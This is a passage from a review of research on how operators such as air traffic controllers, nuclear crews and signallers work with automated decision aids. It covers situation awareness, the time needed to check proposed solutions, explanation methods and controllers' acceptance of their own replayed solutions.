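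The figure of −0.90 rests on very little evidence. Only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown, and both came from a Berlin group that included two of the meta-analysis's own researchers. In the meta-analysis, a breakdown means that the automation stops and the person has to do its job. An operator would be in that position if her proposal tool went blank. If the tool instead proposed something plausible but wrong, she would have to notice the mistake.

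### Professionals in realistic simulators

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) objected that the 18 experiments provide little evidence about trained operators. Only four used anyone other than students. One of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise, and another gave them a futuristic task in a laboratory simulator. Three of the four measured awareness, and it did not fall significantly in any of them as automation increased. Metzger and Parasuraman ran the one experiment with working air traffic controllers, in which more automation made no significant difference to performance, workload or awareness.

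This is a fair criticism of how widely the meta-analysis applies, but it doesn't show that professionals are unaffected. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, and the ranking method counts every difference that isn't statistically significant as a tie.

Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own test, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed nuclear plant operators worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. A computerised procedure system helped them test the plant's pressure relief system. The crews worked with four degrees of automation, starting from fully manual. In some scenarios a valve failed to close, and the crew had to notice the fault and deal with it.

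More automation greatly improved the crews' measured awareness. It did not make them significantly worse at handling the fault or change their workload. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

Wickens and colleagues replied that the stuck valve was the wrong kind of failure for testing the lumberjack effect, which is about what happens when the automated help itself stops or gives wrong steps. The valve was part of the plant, and the procedure system helping the crew kept working. Good help with a procedure could well free an operator to notice a stuck valve. This objection is a convincing defence of the model, but operators need to handle both kinds of failure, and Jamieson and Skraaning's result is good news about failures in the plant. In the crossing example, the stuck valve is like a pilot turning the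 wrong way while the proposal tool is working normally.

The measure of awareness is also questionable. It tested whether operators knew how important different plant readings were at a given moment. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's state matters without knowing whether the valve is open. SAGAT would test whether the operator knew the valve's state. The improvement may therefore reflect better knowledge of what to watch, which is useful but not the knowledge operators fear losing.

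The crews said they felt more out of the loop as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight because performance had not suffered, but Wickens and colleagues thought it deserved more. Like the signallers' complaints about automatic route setting, these ratings are weak evidence of lost awareness, but they may help explain why operators resist tools that do no measurable harm.

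Wickens and colleagues also noted that only eight crews took part in each condition, which may have been too few to detect worse handling of the fault. That could explain why performance did not change, but not why measured awareness rose. The experiment did not measure normal running, so it could not test the full trade-off, but it could test the half that worries operators, which is whether more automation makes a crisis harder to manage.

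Both sides have reasonable arguments, but neither has an experiment that would settle the question. Such an experiment would give professionals a realistic task and a tool that itself fails, and ask them about the current state of the system. It would also need enough crews to make a finding of no difference meaningful. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unclear how well their model applies to real work.

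Jamieson and Skraaning argue more broadly that a level of automation is too crude a description to predict what people will do. They cite a report for the FAA on airlines that had given pilots fixed definitions of automation levels. Several airlines dropped the definitions because pilots use the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in many combinations, which do not fall in a single order from less to more automation. Two proposal tools at the same level could likewise differ greatly in what they display, how early they propose a plan and how easily an operator can change it.

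### Controllers under rising automation

A NASA simulation in 2012 came closer to the situation of the controller in the crossing example. Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at Automation Behavior During a Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, describe how five people worked as radar controllers in five neighbouring sectors of high-altitude airspace near Cleveland. They were current or recently retired front-line managers at the FAA. They went through four stages of automation, and traffic rose with each stage:

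| Stage | Traffic level (aircraft per sector) | Main help with conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18 | The system predicted conflicts |
| Minimum | 22 | Controllers could also try out a route change and see whether it caused a conflict |
| Moderate | 27 | Controllers could also ask for a solution, then send or change it, and saw suggested headings for urgent conflicts |
| Maximum | 36 | The system solved most conflicts itself and passed the rest to the controller |

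The moderate stage resembles a proposal tool, although the controller had to ask for most of the solutions. It had the most conflicts that appeared with three minutes or less to go. These made up 13% of the conflicts that Mercer and colleagues analysed at that stage, compared with 8% at baseline and 4% at the maximum stage. Controllers may have found the moderate stage hard because of these late conflicts. But the late conflicts do not show that controllers had lost track of the situation, because the minimum stage had the same 13% share without any proposed solutions, and traffic was heavier at the moderate stage.

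At the maximum stage, controllers could block the automation from sending instructions to particular aircraft. In *Controller Inhibition of Automated Conflict Resolutions in a Maximum NextGen Condition*, Hunt, Homola and colleagues studied when controllers did this. Controllers used the block in 51 conflicts, seven times after a suggestion from the experimenters. Two of the five controllers accounted for 40 of the 51.

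In those 40 conflicts, the two controllers most often waited for the problem to pass or changed an aircraft's height, apparently to spare aircraft unnecessary turns. The other three controllers sometimes waited too, and the aircraft never came too close when they did. One saw that a climbing aircraft would be safely past another's height in time, blocked the automation and left both aircraft alone while dealing with a separate conflict. Even while supervising twice the normal traffic, these controllers assessed some pairs of aircraft better than the software did.

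This is encouraging, but it covers only conflicts that the controllers noticed and chose to act on, so it can't show how many others they let through without understanding them. The rules may also have affected how closely the controllers watched, because they were not liable for a loss of separation that the automation had failed to detect or report.

The study design makes it hard to tell how automation affected awareness, because traffic doubled between the baseline and the maximum stage, and any change could come from the extra aircraft. Hunt and colleagues write that in a sector with 30 or more aircraft, full situation awareness is impossible without automated help, so no controller working manually at that level could provide a complete picture for comparison. If the automation stopped, even a controller with perfect awareness might have more aircraft than she could separate by hand.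 Giving her 36 aircraft may matter more for safety than any loss of awareness the tool causes.

### Losing skill over months

Losing track of the traffic during a shift is different from losing the ability to control it. A controller who has lost track may catch up within minutes by studying the screen and asking a colleague. If she has become worse at finding solutions, she needs practice, and studying the screen will not help much.

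The experiments above provide almost no evidence about whether automation erodes manual skill. Kaber and Endsley list fading manual skill among the effects of automation, but the students they tested spent 40 minutes on the task and had no long-practised skill to lose. The NASA controllers had one day of training and one day of data collection at each stage. When people in such experiments take over badly, the cause is more likely to be where their attention was than lost skill.

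A proper test would measure how well operators work without the tool, both before it arrives and months later, and compare them with colleagues who never had it. It would also have to measure the skill the tool takes over. A controller who accepts proposals still speaks to pilots and watches aircraft respond, so she could do well on a test of those tasks while getting worse at working out a turn in heavy traffic. The test would need unfamiliar conflicts, because she might solve common ones from habit.

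Researchers cannot yet get this evidence from air traffic control, because so few controllers use proposal tools. Signallers have used automation for long enough, but Balfe did not test their manual skill. A centre that plans to introduce a proposal tool could first record how well its controllers solve conflicts without it, because it will not be able to measure this baseline once everyone has used the tool for a year.

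## How long does it take to understand a proposed solution?

An operator who has kept track of the situation and kept her skills still has to work out whether a proposal is any good. The time and effort this takes is the comprehension cost. A proposal can spare her a search for a solution, but if the comprehension cost is high, she would finish sooner by ignoring the tool.

### When a proposal saves time

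Let S be the time an operator needs to solve a problem alone, C the time she needs to check a proposal, and p the chance that she adopts it. Assume that after rejecting a proposal she has to start afresh. She always spends C, and with probability 1 − p she also spends S, so her expected time with the tool is:

C + (1 − p)S

Without the tool she would spend S. The tool therefore saves time only when C is less than pS.

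Suppose, as an illustration, that a controller needs 40 seconds to find a safe turn for two crossing aircraft and adopts three proposals out of four. Then pS is 30 seconds, and she has to check proposals faster than that to gain anything:

| Time to check a proposal | Average time with the tool | Time when she rejects the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 20 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
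| 30 seconds | 40 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 35 seconds | 45 seconds | 75 seconds |

If a controller adopted only one proposal in ten, she would have to check each one in under four seconds. A tool that controllers seldom agree with can waste their time even if its proposals are easy to check.

It is pessimistic to assume that a controller starts afresh after rejecting a proposal. If she rejects a turn of the northbound aircraft, she has at least looked at the traffic to its west, so her own search may go faster. If checking cut that search from 40 seconds to 20, the tool would save time whenever she could check a proposal in under 35 seconds.

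The formula also overstates the tool's benefit when the operator already has a plan. In the crossing example, the controller had decided to turn the eastbound aircraft before the tool proposed turning the other one. She had already spent her 40 seconds, so any time she spent on the proposal was extra.

The formula also measures only time, not mistakes. An operator who accepts every proposal at a glance has a C close to zero and a p of 1, which makes the tool look ideal. A short checking time is an improvement only if she still catches the bad proposals.

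### The last time to decide

Even if proposals save time on average, an operator can still run out of time when she rejects one. To be sure of having a solution by the deadline for deciding, she needs enough time to check the proposal and then solve the problem herself (C + S).

If a controller has 50 seconds left and needs 40 to find her own solution, she has only 10 seconds to check the proposal if she is to have time to solve the problem herself after rejecting it. If checking takes 20 seconds, she should ignore the proposal and work on her own solution, even though the tool saves her 10 seconds on average.

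The choice is different when she has too little time to solve the problem herself. With 25 seconds left, her own search would take too long, while a 20-second check gives her a three-in-four chance of a plan she is willing to use. The tool is most valuable in this situation, but she also has the strongest reason to accept a plan she doubts, because she has nothing to replace it with.

How often operators face such deadlines depends on the work. According to Mussi and colleagues, grid operators plan preventive actions in advance when they can foresee a problem, and keep fast remedial actions for real time. Railway staff may have only minutes to respond to an accident, and anywhere from minutes to a few hours to reroute trains around a temporary obstruction. When they have a few hours, they can study a plan that would take too long to understand in minutes.

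Operators may also want to wait for more information, which uses up time they need to understand the proposed solution. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support for medical emergencies, suggests that showing clinicians which information was missing might have prompted them to weigh the benefit of waiting against the delay. A tool can show what is missing without recommending anything.

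### Costs that come later

An operator can always spend less time checking a plan, but if she adopts it without understanding it, she may have trouble when it has to change, for example because a pilot refuses a turn that would lead into a storm.

Suppose the controller in the illustration skims each proposal in 10 seconds instead of checking it in 20, and still adopts three out of four. One in five adopted plans later needs changing, and each change takes her longer because she does not know why the plan was built that way. Skimming saves 10 seconds per proposal but leads to an average of 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 of these slower changes, so it loses time overall if each change takes more than about 67 seconds longer. She may also be much busier when she has to make the change.

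Revising a plan that someone else made probably takes more extra time where decisions are tightly connected. Mussi and colleagues note that in a densely used railway network, a local change to the schedule can affect the whole traffic flow and keep affecting it later. They do not measure how long such revisions take, so the extra time needed in practice is unknown.

### Why some solutions are quick to check

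Checking a solution can be far easier than finding one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) compares a good explanation to the certificates that computer scientists use for hard problems. For example, it can take an extremely long search to decide whether three colours are enough to colour a network of points so that no two linked points match. But anyone given a colouring can check it by looking at each link once.

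The main example is a maze. If an AI program only reports that a way out exists, a person has to solve the maze to find out whether that is true. If the program draws the path, she can follow it with a finger and see whether it crosses a wall. A bad path is less informative because it does not prove that the maze has no exit. She still doesn't know whether there is a way out, just as an operator who has rejected a proposal still doesn't know whether another would work.

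Checking becomes much harder if the question is which of three exits has the shortest path. A line to one exit shows that the exit is reachable, but gives no information about the other two. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest path to all three would help. It probably would, but the person would still have to trust that each line was the shortest path to its exit.

Operators, too, can check that a solution is safe more easily than they can check that it is the best one. In the crossing example, the controller can check that the proposed turn is safe by comparing the new track with each nearby aircraft. To check that it is the best turn, she would have to consider the alternatives, which is most of the work of solving the problem herself. A train dispatcher can likewise see that a plan never puts two trains on the same track at once, but she cannot quickly see that no other order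 of trains would cause less delay.

Software can take over part of the checking. A power grid has to stay within its limits even if a line or a power station fails, so a proposed action needs testing against each possible failure as well as the present state. A simulator can run these tests, which no engineer could do by hand. The engineer still has to judge whether the action is worth its cost and whether the simulator has the right information, such as a fire risk near one of the lines.

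The comparison with mazes may overstate how much trained operators gain from proposals. A person facing an unfamiliar maze has to search it, but an experienced controller often recognises a conflict and knows how to resolve it. If she can solve a routine problem in ten seconds, even a very clear proposal can save her little time. Proposals should help more with large or unfamiliar problems, if she can still check them.

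### How long checking takes in practice

Few researchers have timed how long operators take to check a proposed solution. *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (2026) describes a tool that turns an operator's request into possible strategies, simulates them and tests them against constraints. The tool produced a first response for review after about 13 seconds on average, and the whole process took about 608 seconds. The researchers acted as the operators but did not time how long they took to interpret the results. An operator with five minutes to decide could not have waited for the full process, however quickly she understood the results.

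Experiments have measured how quickly air traffic controllers respond to proposed solutions, but a controller may respond quickly because she understood the solution or because she barely looked at it.

Better timings exist for sleep technologists, who label short stretches of a night's recording with the stage of sleep. In *World of ScoreCraft* (2025), AI recommendations cut the time per decision on conventional recordings by about 0.3 seconds, or 13%. That would save about 17 minutes on a recording that takes two hours to label. The technologists spent considerably longer on wrong recommendations when patients had attached the sensors themselves. The researchers thought familiarity with conventional recordings let the technologists dismiss bad advice faster.

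If that is right, trained operators should understand a proposed solution faster than the novices used in most experiments, at least on familiar problems. This advantage would shrink in unusual situations, which is when operators most need help. Labelling a stretch of sleep is also a single judgement, whereas a plan can contain dozens of actions that depend on each other.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, timed 162 members of the public as they checked facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. Thirty per cent of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an explanation written by a language model. The last column of the table is an estimate, worked out from the average accuracy and acceptance that the researchers reported:

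| Help with checking | Time per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | about 40% |

The explanation cut checking time almost in half, but people who relied on it missed more than half of the errors. Their overall accuracy was not significantly lower, because they accepted nearly all of the correct answers. Someone who looked only at speed and overall accuracy would have concluded that the explanation helped.

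The experiment may have understated how much explanations can help. The researchers asked the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. A model that actually looked for mistakes might have done better. Still, a planning tool that explains its own proposal also justifies a choice it has already made.

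### Why this plan and not mine?

One way to help operators understand a proposed solution faster is to answer the questions they have about it. For *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), Krarup, Krivic and colleagues showed 15 people plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions. About 90% of the questions were about why the plan did one thing rather than another. An answer to such a question is called a contrastive explanation.

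Their program answers the question by turning it into a constraint, solving the problem again with that constraint, and showing the two plans side by side. In the crossing example, the controller might ask why the tool wants to turn the northbound aircraft rather than the eastbound one. The program would look for a plan that turns the eastbound aircraft, and she might see that this plan needs a second instruction to move a third aircraft out of the way. She would then know what is wrong with her own idea without tracing every consequence of the tool's plan.

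In tests on standard planning problems, answering a question about a plan added a median of under four seconds of computing time, but one question added almost two minutes. A railway planner would hardly notice a four-second delay, but it would use up a tenth of the time a controller has if she must decide in 40 seconds.

The tests also showed that an operator's question can lead to a better plan. On the harder problems, many of the alternatives were better than the original plan, even though the researchers had generated the questions at random. The planning program does not always find the best solution, and adding a constraint can help it find a better one. An operator who asks why the program did not choose her plan may therefore find that hers is better.

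Krarup and colleagues then asked 20 volunteers to explore a plan for a warehouse until they were satisfied they understood it. Ten saw the two plans with their differences and costs highlighted, and ten saw them without highlighting. The first group was more satisfied with the explanations but spent longer on the plan, an average of 24.2 minutes compared with 21.1. They also asked more questions, an average of 5.1 compared with 3.7, so the highlighting may have encouraged them to explore rather than made the plan harder to understand. The study measured satisfaction and did not test whether either group could spot a bad plan. Volunteers in both groups were new to the plan and under no time pressure, and they took more than 20 minutes on average to feel they understood it.

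A larger experiment did test people's decisions. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who has medication B in mind when an AI recommends A. The doctor would learn from a contrastive explanation that B means a shorter treatment but A is less likely to interact with the patient's other drugs. In the experiment, 628 members of the public chose exercises for fictional people. The AI's suggestion was right about 71% of the time.

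Explanations that compared the AI's suggestion with the choice most people would make did not improve decisions. People who saw them were right 56% of the time, against 58% for people who saw ordinary one-sided explanations, and both groups followed 58% of the wrong suggestions. But the people who saw the comparisons learned more. When they later chose exercises without help, they were right 47% of the time, against 39% for those who had seen one-sided explanations and 32% for those who had never had AI help.

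The test may have been unfair to contrastive explanations, because whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative in the explanation was wrong too. That would not be true for a controller whose own plan is better than the tool's. The gain in learning also bears on the worry about fading skill, although this experiment measured it only minutes after the help ended.

### Correcting the operator's picture

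Sometimes a plan looks strange because the operator and the tool have different information. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, studied this with a simulated rescue robot. The robot is inside a damaged building, and its commander is outside with an old map. The robot takes a long route because rubble blocks the direct corridor. This looks like a mistake to the commander until the robot adds the rubble to her map.

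This kind of explanation is called model reconciliation. The program compares its model of the problem with the person's, then searches for the smallest set of corrections to the person's model that would make its plan the best one there too. In the crossing example, the tool might avoid turning the eastbound aircraft because a military area to the south is about to become active. If the controller did not know this, that one fact could explain the whole proposal.

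In the main experiment, 27 people judged whether the robot's routes were the best possible ones on 12 maps. They won 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation they requested. Most of those who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly. However, about a third of the time, people asked for one even when the route was already the best on their own map. They had all the information they needed, but working out the best route was still difficult, and correcting a person's map does not remove that difficulty.

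Chakraborti and colleagues also compared the robot's best routes with routes that needed no explanation. On average, the best routes had a cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to the commander's map. Routes that already made sense on her old map needed no corrections but had an average cost of 16, nearly three times as much. Bainbridge argued that a computer should use methods its operator can follow, even where another method would be more efficient. These figures suggest that doing so can make a plan much less efficient, and that giving the operator a couple of well-chosen facts may be a more efficient way to make a plan understandable.

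The method requires information about what the operator believes. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that the original version assumed the program had it. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) describes a program that learns which facts people need. In one example, a robot carrying a box detours to an inspection station. The program predicted that people would accept the detour once they heard that fragile boxes need inspection there, because they could work out for themselves that the box was fragile.

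A further difficulty in control rooms is that the operator may have more accurate information than the tool. For example, a signaller may know that a train has broken down when the tool's data doesn't show it. An explanation designed to persuade her to accept the tool's solution would then be a mistake, unless it also listed the facts the tool relied on so that she could spot the error.

### Checking the figures or knowing the situation

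A tool could also make the operator examine a proposal piece by piece. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh tested this on novices who played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars. An AI system produced a landing trajectory for a probe, and the commander had to approve it or abort. Six charts showed figures such as speed, heating and confidence in the landing, with shading for safe, risky and dangerous values. All participants looked at the charts, and half also had to mark each one as good, bad or maybe.

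The researchers separately varied what participants knew about the situation. Before seeing the trajectory, some viewed information about satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry, others viewed it and answered questions about it, and the rest saw none of it. All participants made a decision, learned what the AI recommended and could then change their minds. The study had two phases with 90 people each. The AI's recommendations were always right in the first phase and right 60% of the time in the second.

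Marking the charts did not improve people's judgement in the first phase, and people who marked them tended to report more mental effort and frustration. In the second phase, when the AI was unreliable, people who marked the charts came closer to agreeing with it only as often as it was right, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Information about the situation made a clearer difference. In the first phase, when the AI was right, participants with this information initially agreed with it 80–95% of the time, compared with 60–85% for those without it. In the second phase, those with the information were significantly less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but they still followed about 40% of its wrong recommendations.

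The second result partly reflects the design of the experiment. The journal version, *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, reports that people could tell when to trust the AI, but the AI failed in particular weather conditions, and only the participants who received the extra information could see the weather. The finding is still useful to designers because it shows that a picture of the surroundings could reveal what the AI had failed to take into account, which a chart of the proposed trajectory could not.

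Participants had no time limit, and the extra information took more effort to use. It is not known whether the information would still help if they had only 40 seconds.

### Do explanations help only when they make checking easy?

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that describing how the AI reached the answer usually does not let them do this. For example, an AI program might call a film review positive and highlight the enthusiastic sentences that led it to do so. The highlighting accurately shows the basis for the program's answer, but a reader who looks only at those sentences will miss the reviewer's conclusion at the end that the film was terrible.

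The paper supports the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation made the answer easy to verify, and the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 others, the explanation did not allow verification, and the team did not do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. In the remaining three, the team did beat both, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

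The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and did so after the results were known. The five successes also come from mazes and question answering, which have clear right answers. Many of the failures come from tasks such as predicting whether someone will commit another crime, where no explanation could confirm the prediction.

Experiments that vary the difficulty of checking are better evidence. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) reports five maze studies with 731 people. The researchers varied how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money people could earn, and all three affected how often people accepted wrong answers. They concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could lose by relying on the AI. On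 this view, an operator who approves a proposal without reading it may be making a reasonable choice about her time rather than being careless, and a display that is quicker to check would change her behaviour more than a reminder to be careful.

In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who could compare an answer with paragraphs from the source caught about twice as many errors as people who read an AI's argument for it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large controlled experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when these came with citations or when their explanations contradicted themselves. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes scoring language models on how well their justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones,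 and finds that rewriting a justification with outside information can raise the score.

All of this evidence is about single answers, mostly judged by members of the public without a deadline. If it carries over to operators, a controller would gain more from seeing how close the turn would bring the aircraft to each of its neighbours than from reading why the tool proposed it. She could check those distances against the radar.

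A display of this kind cannot quickly show a controller that the proposed turn is the best one available. For such questions, Fok and Weld suggest relying instead on whichever is more likely to be right in similar cases, the person or the AI. A controller who knew that a tool was excellent with two aircraft in level flight but poor with climbing ones could accept the first kind of proposal almost at once and spend her time on the second. But she can learn this only if she finds out how the proposals she accepted turned out and how the ones she rejected would have turned out.

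## Do air traffic controllers accept their own solutions when a machine proposes them?

A proposal should be easiest to check when it matches what the operator would have done. Signallers complained when automatic route setting did something different. To test how much the difference itself matters, Carl Westin and his colleagues recorded how individual air traffic controllers solved a conflict, then showed each controller their own solution as if a machine had produced it.

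The researchers use the term strategic conformance for how closely a tool's way of solving a problem matches the individual operator's. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) applies the term to the reasoning behind a solution as well as to the solution itself. Two controllers might both turn the eastbound aircraft to the right, one to keep the detour short and the other to avoid a third aircraft. A tool that proposed this turn would match both controllers' solutions, but perhaps only one controller's reasons. The experiments matched only solutions, because a simulator does not record a controller's reasons.

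A tool can match an individual controller only if that controller solves similar conflicts in a similar way. If all controllers solved them the same way, one standard tool would suit everyone and there would be no need to match individuals.

### Disguised replays

The first experiment was part of a European project called MUFASA. Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland took part. They had an average of two and a half years of experience, and three were still finishing their training.

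The controllers first solved conflicts by hand in two-minute runs. In each run, the researchers hid one planned conflict among other traffic. Each controller saw four different conflicts four times each, and the researchers rotated the traffic and renamed the waypoints to disguise the repeats. All the aircraft flew at the same height, so the controllers could use only turns and speed changes.

After a two-week break, the same controllers handled the traffic again with what they believed was an automatic adviser. Half of the proposals were actually the controller's own earlier solutions to the same conflicts. The other half were a colleague's solutions, which were also safe but moved a different aircraft or used a different kind or direction of instruction. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each proposal, and after rejecting one they could solve the conflict their own way.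 The researchers had told them that every proposal would resolve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way, and had encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. Afterwards the controllers said they had not recognised any of their own solutions.

| Measure | Own earlier solution | Colleague's different solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% (192 of 256) | 56.6% (145 of 256) |
| Agreement, in standard deviations from the average | +0.23 | −0.23 |
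| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Response time when accepting | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Response time when rejecting | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

The overall differences in acceptance, agreement and response time were statistically significant. When controllers accept more proposals, they can spend longer checking each one before the tool stops saving time. A controller who needs 40 seconds to solve a conflict alone can spend up to about 23 seconds checking at 57% acceptance, and up to 30 seconds at 75%.

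But the controllers rejected 64 of the 256 proposals (25%) that came from their own earlier work, compared with about 43% of their colleagues' solutions. If they had rejected proposals only because the machine's solutions differed from theirs, they should have rejected almost none of their own.

Part of the gap between 25% and 43% may also reflect the quality of the solutions. The geometry of all four conflicts favoured some solutions over others, and in one conflict 94% of the manual solutions sent the same aircraft ahead of the other. When most controllers choose the better solution, a proposal that has to differ from theirs will tend to be worse, and controllers may have rejected it for that reason.

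Traffic affected acceptance about as much as matching did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of proposals in busy traffic and 57.0% in quiet traffic. The first report on MUFASA suggested that busy controllers had not fully checked the proposals. Westin later argued that their checks were adequate, and that controllers in quiet traffic simply had time to try alternatives. The agreement ratings give some support to the first explanation. Controllers rated their own solutions 0.61 standard deviations above their colleagues' in quiet traffic but only 0.33 above in busy traffic, though the drop was not quite significant. Several controllers also said that under high workload they felt "driven" by the display and cut short their assessment. The simulator ran at four times normal speed, so aircraft flew for 20 simulated seconds during every five seconds a controller spent thinking.

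The researchers also compared two ways of treating a proposal left unanswered for 15 seconds. In one version it lapsed, and in the other it took effect. They found no difference, but controllers seldom let the time run out, so the comparison provides little evidence about how people would respond to a tool that acts unless stopped.

### A follow-up with trainees and experienced controllers

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), Westin, Borst and Hilburn examined why controllers had rejected their own solutions. They ran two experiments in Sweden using the same disguise. This time the aircraft met at right angles, almost exactly as in the crossing example, so neither was the obvious one to move.

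In one experiment, nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 proposals that matched their own solutions (77.8%) and 12 of 18 that did not (66.7%). Acceptance was also higher for matching proposals in MUFASA, but the difference here was only two answers and was far from statistically significant.

The trainees used two displays, one showing which headings were safe at an aircraft's current speed and a fuller one covering its whole range of speeds. They accepted 72.2% of proposals with each. With the fuller display they tended to use more speed changes and agreed slightly more with proposals that did not match their earlier solutions, but neither result was significant. Westin suggests that the fuller display had shown them solutions they had not considered, so their earlier ones no longer reflected their preferences. If so, a tool trained on a controller's past solutions might need retraining whenever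 her display changes.

The other experiment tested for source bias, which means judging the same solution differently depending on whether it is said to come from a person or a machine. Five experienced controllers each received four proposals. The researchers told them that two came from another controller and two from automation. In each pair, one proposal matched the recipient's own style and one did not.

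The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 proposals. The one they rejected was a matching proposal credited to automation, but a single refusal is not evidence of bias. Two of the five controllers said they had accepted proposals they did not agree with. One said he or she had followed all the suggestions and "had no reason to distrust them". The acceptance figures in all these experiments may therefore overstate agreement, because a controller may accept a proposal she considers second-best if she believes it is safe and has other traffic to look after.

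The timing may also have made acceptance easier. Each proposal appeared 20 seconds into the run. When these controllers worked by hand, they first acted on the conflict after an average of 53 seconds, and never before 32 seconds. The researchers wanted the proposals to appear before the controllers had decided what to do, and had aimed for the same in MUFASA. These experiments therefore did not test the situation in the crossing example, where the controller already has a plan.

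Afterwards the five controllers compared the two supposed sources by marking a line between them. Both sources had offered the same solutions, but on average the controllers rated the human's as somewhat safer, by 6.6% of the distance from the neutral midpoint to the end of the line. They also favored the human by 8.6% for efficiency and by 19% for resembling what they would have done themselves. However, two of the five expressed no preference on any question, so these averages reflect the opinions of three people who had seen two proposals from each source. The sources scored about the same on a separate trust questionnaire.

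### Why reject your own solution?

Source bias is one possible explanation for the 25%. MUFASA did not test this, because everyone in it believed that the proposals came from a machine, and none were credited to a person. The follow-up compared the two, but its controllers accepted nearly everything, which left little room for a difference to appear. Some controllers may also resist advice from anyone, so even a clear dislike of the MUFASA proposals might not have been a reaction to machines. Research on how people take advice in other fields is relevant to that question.

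Another possibility is that controllers do not have a single solution to a given conflict. Westin analysed 255 of the manual solutions from MUFASA and counted controllers as consistent if they had solved the same conflict the same way in at least three of four attempts. Between 44% and 100% of the controllers, depending on the conflict, were consistent in choosing which aircraft should pass ahead. They were much less consistent in the details. In one conflict, only one of 16 controllers chose the same aircraft, the same kind of instruction and the same direction at least three times.

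Three out of four is also a lenient standard, since someone who chose between two options by tossing a coin would meet it 62.5% of the time. Almost all the controllers were consistent about the passing order in two of the four conflicts, which is well above chance. But nearly everyone chose the same order in those two conflicts, so the result doesn't show that each controller had a personal style.

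The right-angle conflict in the follow-up gives better evidence of personal habits. Westin and his colleagues looked for four kinds of pattern, such as always turning the same aircraft or always sending the turned aircraft behind the other. Ten of the 14 controllers followed at least one pattern in all four attempts. A controller choosing at random between two options would make the same choice all four times only one time in eight. With four possible patterns, more controllers would match at least one by chance, but probably not ten of the 14.

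Even so, the controllers' actions poorly predicted their stated preferences. Seven of the 14 had consistently solved the conflict by sending one particular aircraft behind the other. When the researchers later asked all 14 how they would prefer to solve it, none chose that solution, and four said they would send the other aircraft behind. Controllers may judge a proposal by the preference they would state, which can differ from what they do when working.

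According to Westin and colleagues, the replays were a mixture of exact copies and averages of a controller's repeated attempts, although the first report on MUFASA describes them as exact. The follow-up used only averages. If a controller had turned an aircraft 10 degrees on one occasion and 30 on another, the average, a 20-degree turn, would match neither.

Controllers may also have learned from their first attempts. The manual session always came first, so a controller who had seen her solution work out badly had a good reason to reject it the second time. Westin found that controllers rejected their own solutions faster than a colleague's. He had expected the opposite, because they would quickly see that a colleague's solution was not what they wanted. He suggests that some of the supposedly matching proposals did not match what the controllers now wanted, or that controllers remembered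 them as poor.

The acceptance rates in the MUFASA data cannot show whether controllers rejected replays of their own solutions because they wanted something different at that moment or because they thought a machine had made them. Suppose controllers accept every proposal that matches what they want at that moment, even from a machine, and accept 56.6% of the rest, as they did with their colleagues' solutions. If only 42% of the replays matched what they wanted, they would accept about 75% overall (42% plus 56.6% of the remaining 58%). That is the observed rate, and it would involve no special reluctance to accept their own solutions from a machine. The rate would be the same if every replay matched what they wanted and they rejected a quarter because they thought a machine had made them. Any mixture of the two explanations would fit equally well.

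The controllers' manual solutions varied so much that inconsistency probably explains a good part of the 25%. To find out how much, researchers could have controllers solve each conflict by hand again in the same session. They could also show every controller the same replay, telling half the controllers that it came from a person and the rest that it came from a machine. They would need far more than five participants.

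### Personal, group and optimised proposals

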